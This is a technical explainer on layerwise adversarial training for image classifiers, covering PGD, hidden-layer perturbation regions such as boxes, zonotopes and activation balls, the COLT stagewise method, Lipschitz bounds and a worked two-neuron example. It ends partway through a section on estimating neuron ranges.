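# Layerwise adversarial training: perturbing hidden activations and freezing earlier layers

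## What it means to attack a hidden layer and to freeze the layers before it

Layerwise adversarial training is a family of methods that aim to make neural networks harder to fool. Ordinary adversarial training trains a network on inputs that an algorithm has altered to cause mistakes. The layerwise methods instead alter the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. In the strictest version, training also runs in stages, and the layers before the one under attack stop learning while the later layers continue. Researchers developed these methods mainly on image classifiers.

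### Adversarial training at the input

An image classifier passes an image's pixel values through a sequence of layers to produce one score per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a simple function to each result. The most common such function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's outputs are called its activations. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the correct class gets a low score.

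A change too slight for a person to notice can alter such a network's answer. To study this, researchers limit the changes they consider, usually by allowing each pixel to change independently by at most $\epsilon$ in either direction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, $\epsilon$ is often 2/255 or 8/255, or two or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, typical values are 0.1 and 0.3 of the full range.

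Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote training against such changes as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula's inner maximisation, an attacker takes an image $x$ with label $y$ and picks the perturbation $\delta$ from the allowed set $S$ that makes the loss $L$ largest. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the data, and training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average small. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer.

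The difficulty lies in the word "really". The loss rises and falls irregularly as $\delta$ varies, and finding its exact maximum is an NP-hard problem, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Training has to make do with an approximation. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

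1. Start at the image, or at a random point of the allowed set around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value, then repeat from step 2.

One round is $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects the result back onto the allowed set. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the image PGD produces. Each round requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so a ten-round attack makes every training step take many times more computation.

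PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will do no better, but the experiment could not rule out an isolated point with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

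### Cutting the network in two

An attack on a hidden layer treats the network as two parts, split at that layer. The layers up to the split form the front, $g$, and the layers after it form the tail, $h$, so the whole network computes $h(g(x))$. An attack on the input adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, which passes through every layer and produces $h(g(x+\delta))$. In a hidden-layer attack, the front processes the clean image and the perturbation $\eta$ is added to its output, producing $h(g(x)+\eta)$, so the search for $\eta$ runs only through the tail.

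Activations have no natural scale like that of pixel brightness, where a limit of two steps has an obvious meaning. Layerwise methods differ mostly in which hidden-layer values the attacker may choose.

The most faithful choice is the reachable set: all activations that the allowed inputs can produce at that layer, or $\{g(x+\delta) : \delta \in S\}$. A perfect search of this set would find exactly the worst case that a perfect search of the inputs finds. But the front folds and stretches the simple cube of allowed images into a complicated shape, and nobody has a cheap description of it. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, therefore worked with an outer region, a convex set that encloses the whole reachable set and usually some extra space as well. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its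 points stays inside it.)

The two most important kinds of outer region here are boxes and zonotopes. A box gives each neuron an interval, from the lowest to the highest value it might take, but doesn't capture how neurons vary together. A zonotope with centre $a$ and matrix $A$ consists of all points $a + Ae$, where each entry of $e$ lies between −1 and 1. Geometrically, it is a cube that a linear map has stretched, tilted and flattened. Several neurons can depend on the same entry of $e$, so a zonotope can represent how they vary together.

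The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates the difference with a picture. Suppose two neurons both copy the same pixel, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Their reachable values, plotted against each other, form the diagonal of a square. The smallest box containing that diagonal is the whole square, but a zonotope can match the diagonal exactly. If the tail subtracts one neuron from the other, the result is 0 for every real image. But an attacker who searches the box can pick the corner where one neuron is 1 and the other is 0, which gives 1. That corner is a spurious point, meaning that it lies in the searched region but no allowed input produces it.

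Zonotopes also contain spurious points. They pass through weighted sums exactly, but *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that no linear image of a cube can follow the ReLU's kink at zero, so an extra error term has to cover the gap. For a neuron whose value $z$ before the ReLU runs from −1 to 1, the usual construction replaces the ReLU's bent graph with a slanted band between $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1/2$. At $z = 0$ the true output is 0, but the band allows values up to 1/2. A neuron needs such a band only if its range crosses zero, and each band adds error that carries into deeper layers.

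Zonotopes are more precise than boxes but also take more computation. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best current methods for training provably robust networks rely on boxes, despite their looseness, because boxes take so little computation.

A simpler option is the activation ball, which contains every activation $g(x)+\eta$ with $\|\eta\| \le r$, where $g(x)$ is the clean activation and $r$ is a chosen radius. It requires no calculation about the front, but it has no fixed relation to the reachable set. It can be too large in some directions and too small in others, whereas an outer region can only err by being too large. In the example of the two copying neurons, let the clean activation be (0.5, 0.5) and the radius 0.1. The ball then includes (0.55, 0.45), which no image produces, and leaves out (1, 1), which a permitted image does produce.

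A latent adversarial example is a point in the region the attacker searches that makes the tail give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (Fan and Li, 2020) uses the term for points inside zonotopes, but it applies equally to points inside balls. Finding one does not prove that a harmful image exists, because the point may be spurious, meaning that no allowed image produces it.

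### Two practices under one name

The phrase "layerwise adversarial training" covers two procedures that share little beyond the place of the attack.

The phrase "layerwise adversarial training" comes from the title of a paper by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (2017). They perturb the activations of many layers while training the whole network. To save computation, they don't search for new perturbations, but store each layer's gradients from the previous batch and use them to perturb the activations of the current one. Their main aim was regularisation, meaning better accuracy on ordinary images outside the training set, and they treated robustness to attack as a secondary benefit. The procedure doesn't freeze any layers or restrict the perturbed activations to the reachable set. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of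 Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) introduced the name latent adversarial training (LAT) for a related method, which takes adversarially trained networks and trains them further against perturbations at a hidden layer. Both methods are forms of joint training, in which the front and tail learn together.

The second practice trains the network in stages. Its main example is convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), which Balunovic and Vechev (2020) presented in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*. A verifier (a program that tries to prove the network robust) computes a convex outer region at a hidden layer, and an adversary searches that region for points at which the proof would fail. The later layers train on these points. Then the attack moves one layer deeper, and the layer it has just passed is frozen along with those before it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues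 (2020) built on COLT in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, training a small CIFAR-10 network in four stages of 200 passes through the training data each.

The outer region for a given image depends only on the front's weights, so freezing them keeps the region fixed while the tail learns to handle it. In joint training, the region shifts with every update. The drawback of freezing is that if the front maps two different classes to nearly the same activations, it can no longer learn to separate them, and the tail has to classify the images from those activations.

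### Certified and attacked accuracy

Researchers measure the resulting robustness in two ways. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved safe against every allowed perturbation. Attacked accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under one particular attack, such as PGD. True robust accuracy lies between the two.

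Certified accuracy errs on the low side because an image the verifier can't decide counts against the network even if no harmful perturbation exists. The verifier may have found a spurious point or run out of time. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) used a time limit of 1,800 seconds. SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), which developed COLT, warns users of its code that certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days.

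Attacked accuracy tends to be too high because an attack that finds no mistakes may have been too weak. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a stronger attack finds more mistakes, which lowers the measured accuracy towards its true value.

The same ordering holds in reverse for the losses used in training. Fan and Li write that the loss at the point an attack finds is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most the bound a verifier computes. Plain adversarial training lowers the loss at the attack's point and certified training lowers the verifier's bound, but neither directly lowers the true worst-case loss.

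The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack depends heavily on how the network was trained. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues report that their own method averages 61.97% certified accuracy, 66.39% under attack and 78.19% on unaltered images, so the true robust accuracy lies within a range of about four and a half points. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, reports a far wider gap. On MNIST at 0.1, a network trained with an adversarial method called EDAC kept 98.95% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could certify almost none of it. A network trained with a certified method called TAPS scored 98.58% under attack and 98.52% certified. The EDAC network may well be about as robust as the TAPS network, but it is not in a form that a verifier can handle. Comparing its certified accuracy with the TAPS network's accuracy under attack would therefore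 not show which resists attack better.

Layerwise work also uses a score that Xu and colleagues call latent robustness, which is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when the attack happens at a hidden layer. The score helps track training, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness at the input, because spurious points lower it and an incomplete search for attacks raises it.

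### What each kind of experiment can test

Experiments that measure certified accuracy mostly concern the stagewise practice, comparing COLT and its descendants with joint certified training. But COLT doesn't only freeze layers. De Palma and colleagues note that it also uses a different regularisation weight and training radius at every stage, so those settings might explain part of any lead it has.

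Experiments that train all layers of an image classifier jointly on perturbed activations, and then attack the classifier, can show whether hidden perturbations help against attacks on the input, but they reveal little about freezing. Comparisons between layers are more relevant to freezing because they examine which layers make a network vulnerable and which must be trained to make it robust. For example, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* treats the first layers of an image network as a fixed feature extractor and examines how much of the network's vulnerability they account for.

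Work on language models and graph networks goes back to training all the layers jointly, usually with the perturbation confined to a ball around the hidden activations. The inputs to these models are words or connections, which can't be shifted by 2/255 the way a pixel value can, so a small step in activation space has no obvious counterpart at the input.

The evidence needs to establish whether freezing the earlier layers makes the worst-case search easier, and whether robustness gained at a hidden layer holds at the input, where a real attacker has to work. An easier search does not guarantee robustness at the input, because even a perfect search of an activation ball can miss activations that real inputs produce.

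## Theory: when robustness at a hidden layer implies robustness at the input

Robustness at a hidden layer implies robustness at the input only if the network answers correctly for every activation that an attacker can produce at that layer by changing the input. An outer region contains all of these activations by construction. A ball in activation space contains them only if its radius is large enough, and the required radius depends on the earlier layers, so it can change while those layers are still being trained.

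### Why an outer region is enough

Take an image $x$ with label $y$ and a set $S$ of allowed perturbations. Let $R$ be the reachable set at the chosen layer, and let $C$ be an outer region, meaning a set that contains $R$. If the tail classifies every point of $C$ as $y$, then the whole network classifies every allowed input as $y$.

The claim holds because, for every perturbation $\delta$ in $S$, the activation $g(x+\delta)$ lies in $R$ by definition, and $R$ is contained in $C$. The tail $h$ outputs $y$ everywhere in $C$, so $h(g(x+\delta)) = y$.

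Nothing in this argument depends on the shape of $C$, the depth of the layer or the way anyone trained the network. It also works with margins. Let $m(z)$ be the score the tail gives the correct class at activation $z$, minus the highest score it gives any other class. The answer is right when $m(z)$ is positive, and

$$\min_{z \in C} m(z) \;\le\; \min_{z \in R} m(z) \;=\; \min_{\delta \in S} m\big(g(x+\delta)\big).$$

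If the left-hand side is positive, the network is robust on this image. A negative value is inconclusive because the worst point of $C$ may be spurious. Wong and Kolter's method is therefore guaranteed to detect every adversarial example, but it may also flag some harmless inputs.

The requirement to cover every point in the region is hard to check. The adversary in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* tests only finitely many points, so even if it finds none where the proof fails, there may be one between them. A failed attack inside an outer region is therefore not a proof, however large the region is.

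Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, deliberately use such an incomplete search. Their method, TAPS, computes a box at a hidden layer and runs PGD inside it. The box's spurious points raise the loss estimate, while PGD's incomplete search lowers it. These errors partly cancel, often giving a better estimate of the true worst-case loss than a full box computation. But nobody can say which error is larger for a particular image, so Mao and colleagues call the method unsound. Proving the trained network robust still requires a separate verifier.

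Even a perfect search can miss a mistake if it maximises the wrong quantity. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, equals $\ln(1 + \sum_i e^{d_i})$, where $d_i$ is the score of rival class $i$ minus the score of the correct class. With two rivals that both trail the correct class by 0.1, the loss is about 1.03 and the input is classified correctly. If one rival instead leads by 0.1 and the other trails by 3, the input is misclassified, but the loss is lower, at about 0.77. A search for the highest loss would therefore choose the correctly classified point over the misclassified one. Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by running a separate search against each rival class, though the gradient steps may still stop too early.

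### How large an activation ball has to be

To draw a conclusion about the input from an activation ball, one needs to know how far the front can move an activation when the input moves a little. Say that the front stretches distances from $x$ by at most $L$ if

$$\|g(x') - g(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\| \quad \text{for every input } x'.$$

Such an $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. If the tail predicts $y$ at every activation within distance $r$ of $g(x)$, then the network predicts $y$ at every input within distance $r/L$ of $x$.

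Any input $x'$ with $\|x'-x\| \le r/L$ has an activation within $L \cdot r/L = r$ of the clean activation, and that activation is therefore inside the ball where the tail is correct.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) give this proof in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* and admit that the theorem is "somewhat trivial". Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) had already proved the same bound in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, for networks whose tails they certify by adding random noise to the activations. Their printed theorem mistakenly puts the stretching condition on the tail, but their proof correctly applies it to the front. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses the same step to carry a guarantee from the hidden space of a pretrained network back to its inputs.

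The bound restates the containment result. An attacker who can move the input by at most $\varepsilon$ can move the activation by at most $L\varepsilon$, so a ball of radius $L\varepsilon$ contains the whole reachable set and is an outer region. A smaller ball may leave part of the set outside.

If the tail is correct within $r = 1$ and the front multiplies its input by 1 ($L = 1$), the network is robust to input radius 1. With the same tail and a front that multiplies by 10 ($L = 10$), the network is guaranteed to be robust only to input radius 0.1. Both networks would get the same score under an attack on the hidden layer.

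The bound's usefulness depends on how tight the known value of $L$ is, and Khan and colleagues point out that computing the best value exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Zeng and colleagues avoid this computation by building the front from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the norm of their input, and replacing the ReLU with an operation that sorts activations within groups. This gives the front $L = 1$, so the radius they certify at the hidden layer holds unchanged at the input.

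Khan and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. For each training image, they draw one noisy neighbour and add a penalty if the front's outputs for the two are more than $L$ times as far apart as the inputs. This discourages stretching along the sampled directions but cannot rule it out along others, so they call the resulting robustness empirical, not certified.

Their experiment also shows that freezing the front and keeping a wide margin at the hidden layer did not protect the input when $L$ was uncontrolled. They trained each small front with a linear tail, froze the front, and then fitted two further tails that keep a wide margin between classes. One of these assigns an activation to the class of the nearest stored example, or prototype. Its safe radius at the hidden layer is half the difference between the distance to the nearest wrong prototype and the distance to the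 right one. On MNIST, under a PGD attack of size 0.20, all the models with ordinary fronts essentially collapsed, including the one with the prototype tail. With the penalty on stretching, the prototype model kept about 52.9% accuracy.

These papers measure Euclidean distance, whereas image attacks usually limit the change to each pixel separately. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing every one of them by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74. To cover the usual attack, $r/L$ would have to reach about 1.74, which is much larger than 8/255.

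### How a trainable front can defeat a fixed radius

In joint training the factor of 10 from the example above need not be an accident of design. Training can produce it.

Multiply the front's output by a constant $c$, and let the tail divide by $c$ before it does anything else. On real inputs nothing changes, since $h(c\,g(x)/c) = h(g(x))$. Under a hidden-layer attack, however, the network now computes

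$$h\!\left(\frac{c\,g(x)+\eta}{c}\right) = h\!\left(g(x)+\frac{\eta}{c}\right).$$

The attacker is still limited to $\|\eta\| \le r$, but a perturbation of size $r$ now has the effect that one of size $r/c$ had before. As $c$ grows, the worst-case loss in the ball falls towards the loss on the clean image, but the network remains exactly as easy to fool at the input.

A ReLU network can scale up its hidden activations without changing its output on unperturbed inputs. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $c$, it is enough to multiply the weights and biases of the front's last layer by $c$ and divide the weights of the tail's first layer by $c$, leaving that layer's biases alone. When $c > 1$, a hidden perturbation of fixed size then has less effect on the output. This lowers the hidden-layer loss, so gradient descent pushes the network toward larger activations. How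 far a given training run goes in that direction is an empirical question, but a falling hidden-layer loss is poor evidence of robustness unless something constrains the scale of the activations.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, met this problem when they perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. They saw that the model could make any bounded perturbation insignificant by learning embeddings with very large norm. Their remedy was to replace each embedding $v_k$ with a normalised one:

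$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

Here $\mathrm{E}(v)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ are the mean and variance of the embeddings, with each word weighted by its frequency in the training data. If the model multiplies all its embeddings by 10, the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold and $\bar v_k$ stays the same. The attack acts on $\bar v_k$, so scaling the embeddings doesn't weaken it.

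Normalisation fixes the overall spread of the activations, which is enough to stop inflation, but it does not limit how sharply the front responds near a particular input. For example, suppose the front multiplies a single number by 10 and clips the result to [−1, 1]. If half the data is at −0.1 and half at 0.1, the activations are −1 and 1. These already have mean 0 and variance 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged. A tail that is correct within 0.5 of each activation then protects the input only within 0.05, so a guarantee at the input still requires $L$.

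Freezing the front blocks inflation more directly. While the front's weights are frozen, $c$ and $L$ cannot change, so a ball of radius $r$ covers the same inputs throughout a training stage. The tail can lower its worst-case loss only by handling the activations in that ball better. But freezing also preserves a bad front. If the front multiplies its inputs by 10 when it is frozen, $r = 1$ will cover an input radius of 0.1 from then on.

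Making $L$ as small as possible does not solve the problem either. Zeng and colleagues show that multiplying a front by a constant leaves the certified input radius unchanged, because the tail's safe radius and $L$ change by the same factor. Khan and colleagues make the same point about their penalty. A smaller $L$ also brings the classes closer together at the hidden layer, which shrinks $r$, so the ratio $r/L$ does not necessarily grow as $L$ falls. In the extreme case, a front that maps every image to the same activation has $L = 0$ but is useless for classification.

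Outer regions avoid inflation without any normalisation. A verifier computes them from the front, so if the front's output grows tenfold, the region does too, and the attacker is no weaker. This also holds in joint training, so a method such as COLT does not need freezing to stop inflation, and any benefit freezing brings there must have another cause.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) limit perturbations to a ball. Because neurons can have very different ranges, they also tried a distance that accounts for each neuron's spread, and found no clear difference in results from the plain distance. They clip perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch. This keeps the attack away from extreme values but does not prevent inflation, because the permitted range grows with the activations.

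### Two ways for a ball to miss its target

Even at a fixed scale, a ball and a reachable set can differ in shape. In the earlier example, two neurons copy one pixel, and the ball has radius 0.1 and center (0.5, 0.5). Two different tails attached to this front fail in opposite ways.

Suppose one tail has the margin $0.9 - h_1$, where $h_1$ is the first neuron's value. Inside the ball $h_1$ never exceeds 0.6, so the margin is at least 0.3 and the tail is robust on the whole ball. But an allowed image with the pixel at 1 produces an activation outside the ball, where the margin is −0.1, so the network fails on that image.

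Suppose another tail has the margin $0.05 - |h_1 - h_2|$. Every image makes the two neurons equal, so the margin is 0.05 on all of them and the network is perfectly robust at the input. But the ball contains (0.55, 0.45), where the margin is −0.05, so input robustness does not imply ball robustness. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* reports that hidden layers can remain fragile in networks that resist input attacks well. One reason is that training on inputs controls the tail only at activations that inputs produce.

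A larger ball fixes the first fault but worsens the second. To contain every reachable activation of the copying front, the ball needs a radius of about 0.71, the distance from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). A ball of that size also contains (1, 0), the worst corner of the box. No radius covers all the reachable activations while excluding the spurious ones.

Whether spurious points do harm depends on the purpose of the training. Mao and colleagues want robustness to a fixed set of input changes. For that purpose the points are only harmful, because training the tail on activations that will never occur lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, an effect they call over-regularisation. Casper and colleagues also note that real inputs cannot produce every hidden state, but they expect training on the extra states to help against failures that developers have not found, such as hidden triggers planted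 in the training data or new kinds of attack.

The two positions are compatible, because an activation that is spurious for shifts of 8/255 per pixel may be reachable by some other change to the image that nobody listed in advance. But neither theorem above applies to unlisted changes, so the evidence for Casper and colleagues' approach has to come from experiments.

### A small network worked through

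A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the regions exactly. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from −1 to 1, around a clean input of (0, 0). The front computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and the tail's margin is $2.5 - h_1 - h_2$. The network is robust if the margin stays positive, so the task is to find how large $h_1 + h_2$ can get.

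If both sums are positive, then $h_1 + h_2 = (x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2) = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the total equals that one, which is also at most 2. The true worst-case margin is therefore 0.5, so the network is robust. This margin occurs, for instance, at the input (1, 0), where both neurons equal 1. The reachable set of $(h_1, h_2)$ is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

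Each sum ranges from −2 to 2, so each neuron ranges from 0 to 2. The box formed by these ranges includes the corner where both neurons equal 2 and the margin is $2.5 - 4 = -1.5$. No input produces that corner, because $x_2$ would have to be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second.

**The zonotope.** This calculation needs the general form of the slanted band that replaces the ReLU. Let a neuron's value $z$ before the ReLU range from $l$ to $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. Draw the straight line from the ReLU's value at $l$, which is 0, to its value at $u$, which is $u$. The slope of this line is

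$$\lambda = \frac{u}{u-l},$$

and its equation is $\lambda z - \lambda l$. The ReLU's graph lies on or below this line, because the graph bends upwards. It also lies on or above the parallel line $\lambda z$ through the origin, because $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The gap between the two lines is $-\lambda l$ everywhere. Half of that gap is

$$\mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)},$$

so the line halfway between them is $\lambda z + \mu$, and the band extends $\mu$ above and below it. The zonotope replaces the ReLU's output with

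$$\lambda z + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad -1 \le e_{\text{new}} \le 1.$$

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) gives the same formula. The number $\mu$ appears twice, once as a shift and once as a half-width. The slope also minimizes the band's height. A band with parallel sides of slope $\lambda$ that covers the ReLU on this range has a height of at least $\max\{u(1-\lambda), -\lambda l\}$, which is smallest when the two expressions are equal, at $\lambda = u/(u-l)$. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* derives the same limit on the slope from a drawing of the band.

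In the small network $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ for both neurons, so $\lambda = 2/4 = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4/8 = 0.5$. The zonotope is

$$h_1 = 0.5(x_1+x_2) + 0.5 + 0.5e_3, \qquad h_2 = 0.5(x_1-x_2) + 0.5 + 0.5e_4.$$

When we add the two, $x_2$ cancels, leaving $h_1 + h_2 = x_1 + 1 + 0.5e_3 + 0.5e_4$. The largest value is $1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3$, where the margin is −0.5. With $x_2 = 0$, the worst point is (1.5, 1.5). The real network maps the same input, (1, 0), to (1, 1), so the extra 0.5 in each neuron is the band's error. A perfect search of the zonotope would return this spurious point, and the proof would fail even though the network is robust.

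The appendix of Xu and colleagues omits this shift from the update of the zonotope's centre at a ReLU, probably by mistake. In this example, the omission would cap $h_1$ at 1.5 and exclude the activation (2, 0), which the input (1, 1) produces. The region would then no longer be an outer region, so the containment proof would not apply to it.

The front of the network stretches distances by at most $\sqrt 2$, because $(x_1+x_2)^2 + (x_1-x_2)^2 = 2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ and the ReLU never moves two values further apart. The corners of the input square lie at distance $\sqrt 2$ from the centre, so a ball of radius 2 around the centre's activation covers every reachable activation. The worst margin in this ball is −0.33, at about (1.41, 1.41), which understates the true worst margin of 0.5. A ball of radius 1 overstates it, with a worst margin of 1.09.

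| Region searched | Worst point | Worst margin | Constant the tail would need in place of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable set | (1, 1) | 0.5 | more than 2 |
| Ball of radius 2 | (1.41, 1.41) | −0.33 | more than 2.83 |
| Zonotope | (1.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | more than 3 |
| Box | (2, 2) | −1.5 | more than 4 |

The last column shows the effect of spurious points. Training can make the proof succeed by raising the constant in the tail's margin, which tilts every decision towards this class. A constant just above 2 would be enough for the real inputs, but the proof over the whole box requires twice that. With the larger constant, the tail classifies images of the other class correctly only when the evidence for that class is much stronger.

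The ball does better than the zonotope here, and it is exact for a round set of inputs. The tail is correct at every hidden-layer distance below $2.5/\sqrt 2 \approx 1.77$, and dividing by $L = \sqrt 2$ gives an input radius of 1.25. The margin is exactly zero at the input (1.25, 0), so no larger radius would be correct. The bound leaves the original question open only because the corners of the square are at distance 1.41, outside this radius.

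The zonotope's advantage over the box also depends on the tail. The zonotope has the largest area, 7 against the box's 4 and the triangle's 2, and it includes negative activations, which no ReLU can produce. It still gives a tighter bound than the box on this margin because it preserves the relationship between the neurons: $x_2$ raises one while lowering the other. That relationship doesn't help for a tail with the margin $h_1 + 0.5$. The box then gives the correct worst case of 0.5, while the zonotope includes values of $h_1$ down to −1 and gives −0.5.

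## Theory: why freezing earlier layers makes the worst-case search easier

In the small network above, we found the worst point of the zonotope with a line of algebra. Real networks have tens of thousands of neurons, and COLT has to search for that point for every image in every batch. This search is easier than a search over pixels for several reasons, but only one of them depends on freezing the earlier layers. The others come from starting the attack at a hidden layer, so they can also help joint training.

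### How COLT trains a network

Count each weighted sum and the ReLU after it as one layer, and write $C_j(x)$ for the region the attacker searches at the output of layer $j$. $C_0(x)$ is simply the set of allowed images. Xu and colleagues set out the procedure in their appendix:

1. Run PGD on the pixels and train the whole network on the results. This stage is ordinary adversarial training, apart from some added penalties.
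2. Freeze the first layer. For each image in the batch, compute a zonotope $C_1(x)$ that encloses everything this layer can output for the allowed images.
3. Start at a random point of the zonotope and take several gradient steps that raise the tail's loss, returning to the zonotope after each step.
4. Update the tail's weights to lower the loss at the point the search has reached. Repeat the zonotope computation, the search and the update over the training data for a fixed number of passes.
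5. Freeze one more layer, compute the zonotopes one layer deeper, and train the shorter tail in the same way.

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues use eight search steps of size 0.25 per image. On MNIST they use 40 steps of size 0.035.

De Palma and colleagues write out everything that COLT minimises while it attacks layer $j$. With $h^j$ for the tail after that layer and $\theta^j$ for the tail's weights, the objective is

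$$\min_{\theta^j}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\kappa\Big(\max_{z\in C_j(x)} L(h^j(z),y)+\rho_j\sum_k [-l_k]_+[u_k]_+\Big)+(1-\kappa)\max_{z\in C_{j-1}(x)}L(h^{j-1}(z),y)\Big]+\gamma\|\theta^j\|_1.$$

The number $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1 early in each stage. Training therefore begins with the attack from the previous stage and shifts gradually to the new one, so the loss doesn't jump when the attack moves deeper. The last term favours small weights.

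The sum is over the neurons of the next layer, whose values before the ReLU range from $l_k$ to $u_k$. The notation $[t]_+$ means $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so a neuron adds to the sum only if its range crosses zero. Its contribution is then $-u_k l_k$. This is the area of the slanted band that a zonotope needs for that neuron, since the band is $-u_k l_k/(u_k-l_k)$ high and $u_k-l_k$ wide. The penalty therefore shrinks the bands of the layer that COLT is about to freeze.

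COLT also computes its regions for larger perturbations than it will later certify. De Palma and colleagues give enlargement factors between 1.05 and about 1.5 for the CIFAR-10 experiments, and the factor decreases from stage to stage.

### Clipping instead of projecting

PGD can return to the allowed set of pixel values by clipping each pixel separately. A zonotope has slanted faces, and there is no simple formula for finding the nearest point inside it, so projecting directly would require solving another optimisation problem after every step.

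COLT avoids this by searching over $e$, the vector in the zonotope's formula $a+Ae$, instead of over the activations. Xu and colleagues credit this way of writing the region to Wong and Kolter. Every permitted $e$ gives a point of the zonotope, and every point of the zonotope comes from at least one $e$, so

$$\max_{z\in C}L(h(z),y)=\max_{e\in[-1,1]^m}L(h(a+Ae),y).$$

The right-hand side is a search over a cube. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $e$ is $A^{\mathsf T}\nabla_z L$, so one step of the search is

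$$e\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(e+\alpha A^{\mathsf T}\nabla_z L,\,-1,\,1\big),\qquad z\leftarrow a+Ae.$$

This change of variables does not move the maximum, but it changes the path the search takes towards it. Before clipping, a step moves the activation by $\alpha AA^{\mathsf T}\nabla_z L$, whereas a step taken directly in activation space would move it by $\alpha\nabla_z L$. The search therefore moves further in the directions in which the zonotope is long.

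The centre $a$ and the matrix $A$ come from passing the set of allowed images through the front. A weighted sum with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns $a$ into $Wa+b$ and $A$ into $WA$. A ReLU multiplies each neuron's entry of $a$ and row of $A$ by a slope, which is 1 if the neuron is always on, 0 if it is always off, and the band's slope $\lambda$ if its range crosses zero. Each neuron whose range crosses zero also adds the band's shift $\mu$ to its entry of $a$ and gives $A$ a new column with $\mu$ in that neuron's row. At a deep layer, $e$ therefore has one entry for every pixel value and one for every earlier neuron whose range crossed zero.

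### Estimating each neuron's range

The slopes and shifts depend on $l$ and $u$, which COLT needs for every neuron before every ReLU. In principle they are easy to get. Neuron $k$ has the value $a_k+\sum_j A_{kj}e_j$, which is largest when each $e_j$ is 1 or −1 to match the sign of $A_{kj}$. This gives

$$u_k=a_k+\sum_j|A_{kj}|,\qquad l_k=a_k-\sum_j|A_{kj}|.$$

The size of $A$ is a problem. The first layer of Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has about 33,000 neurons and an image has 3,072 pixel values, so the full matrix has about 100 million entries for one image. Most of them are zero at this depth because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, but the matrix becomes dense in later layers and gains columns at every ReLU.

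A sum without the absolute values would take little computation, because the program can compute $Ar$ for any fixed list of numbers $r$ without constructing $A$. It passes $r$ through the front's weighted sums and slopes, much as it passes an image through.

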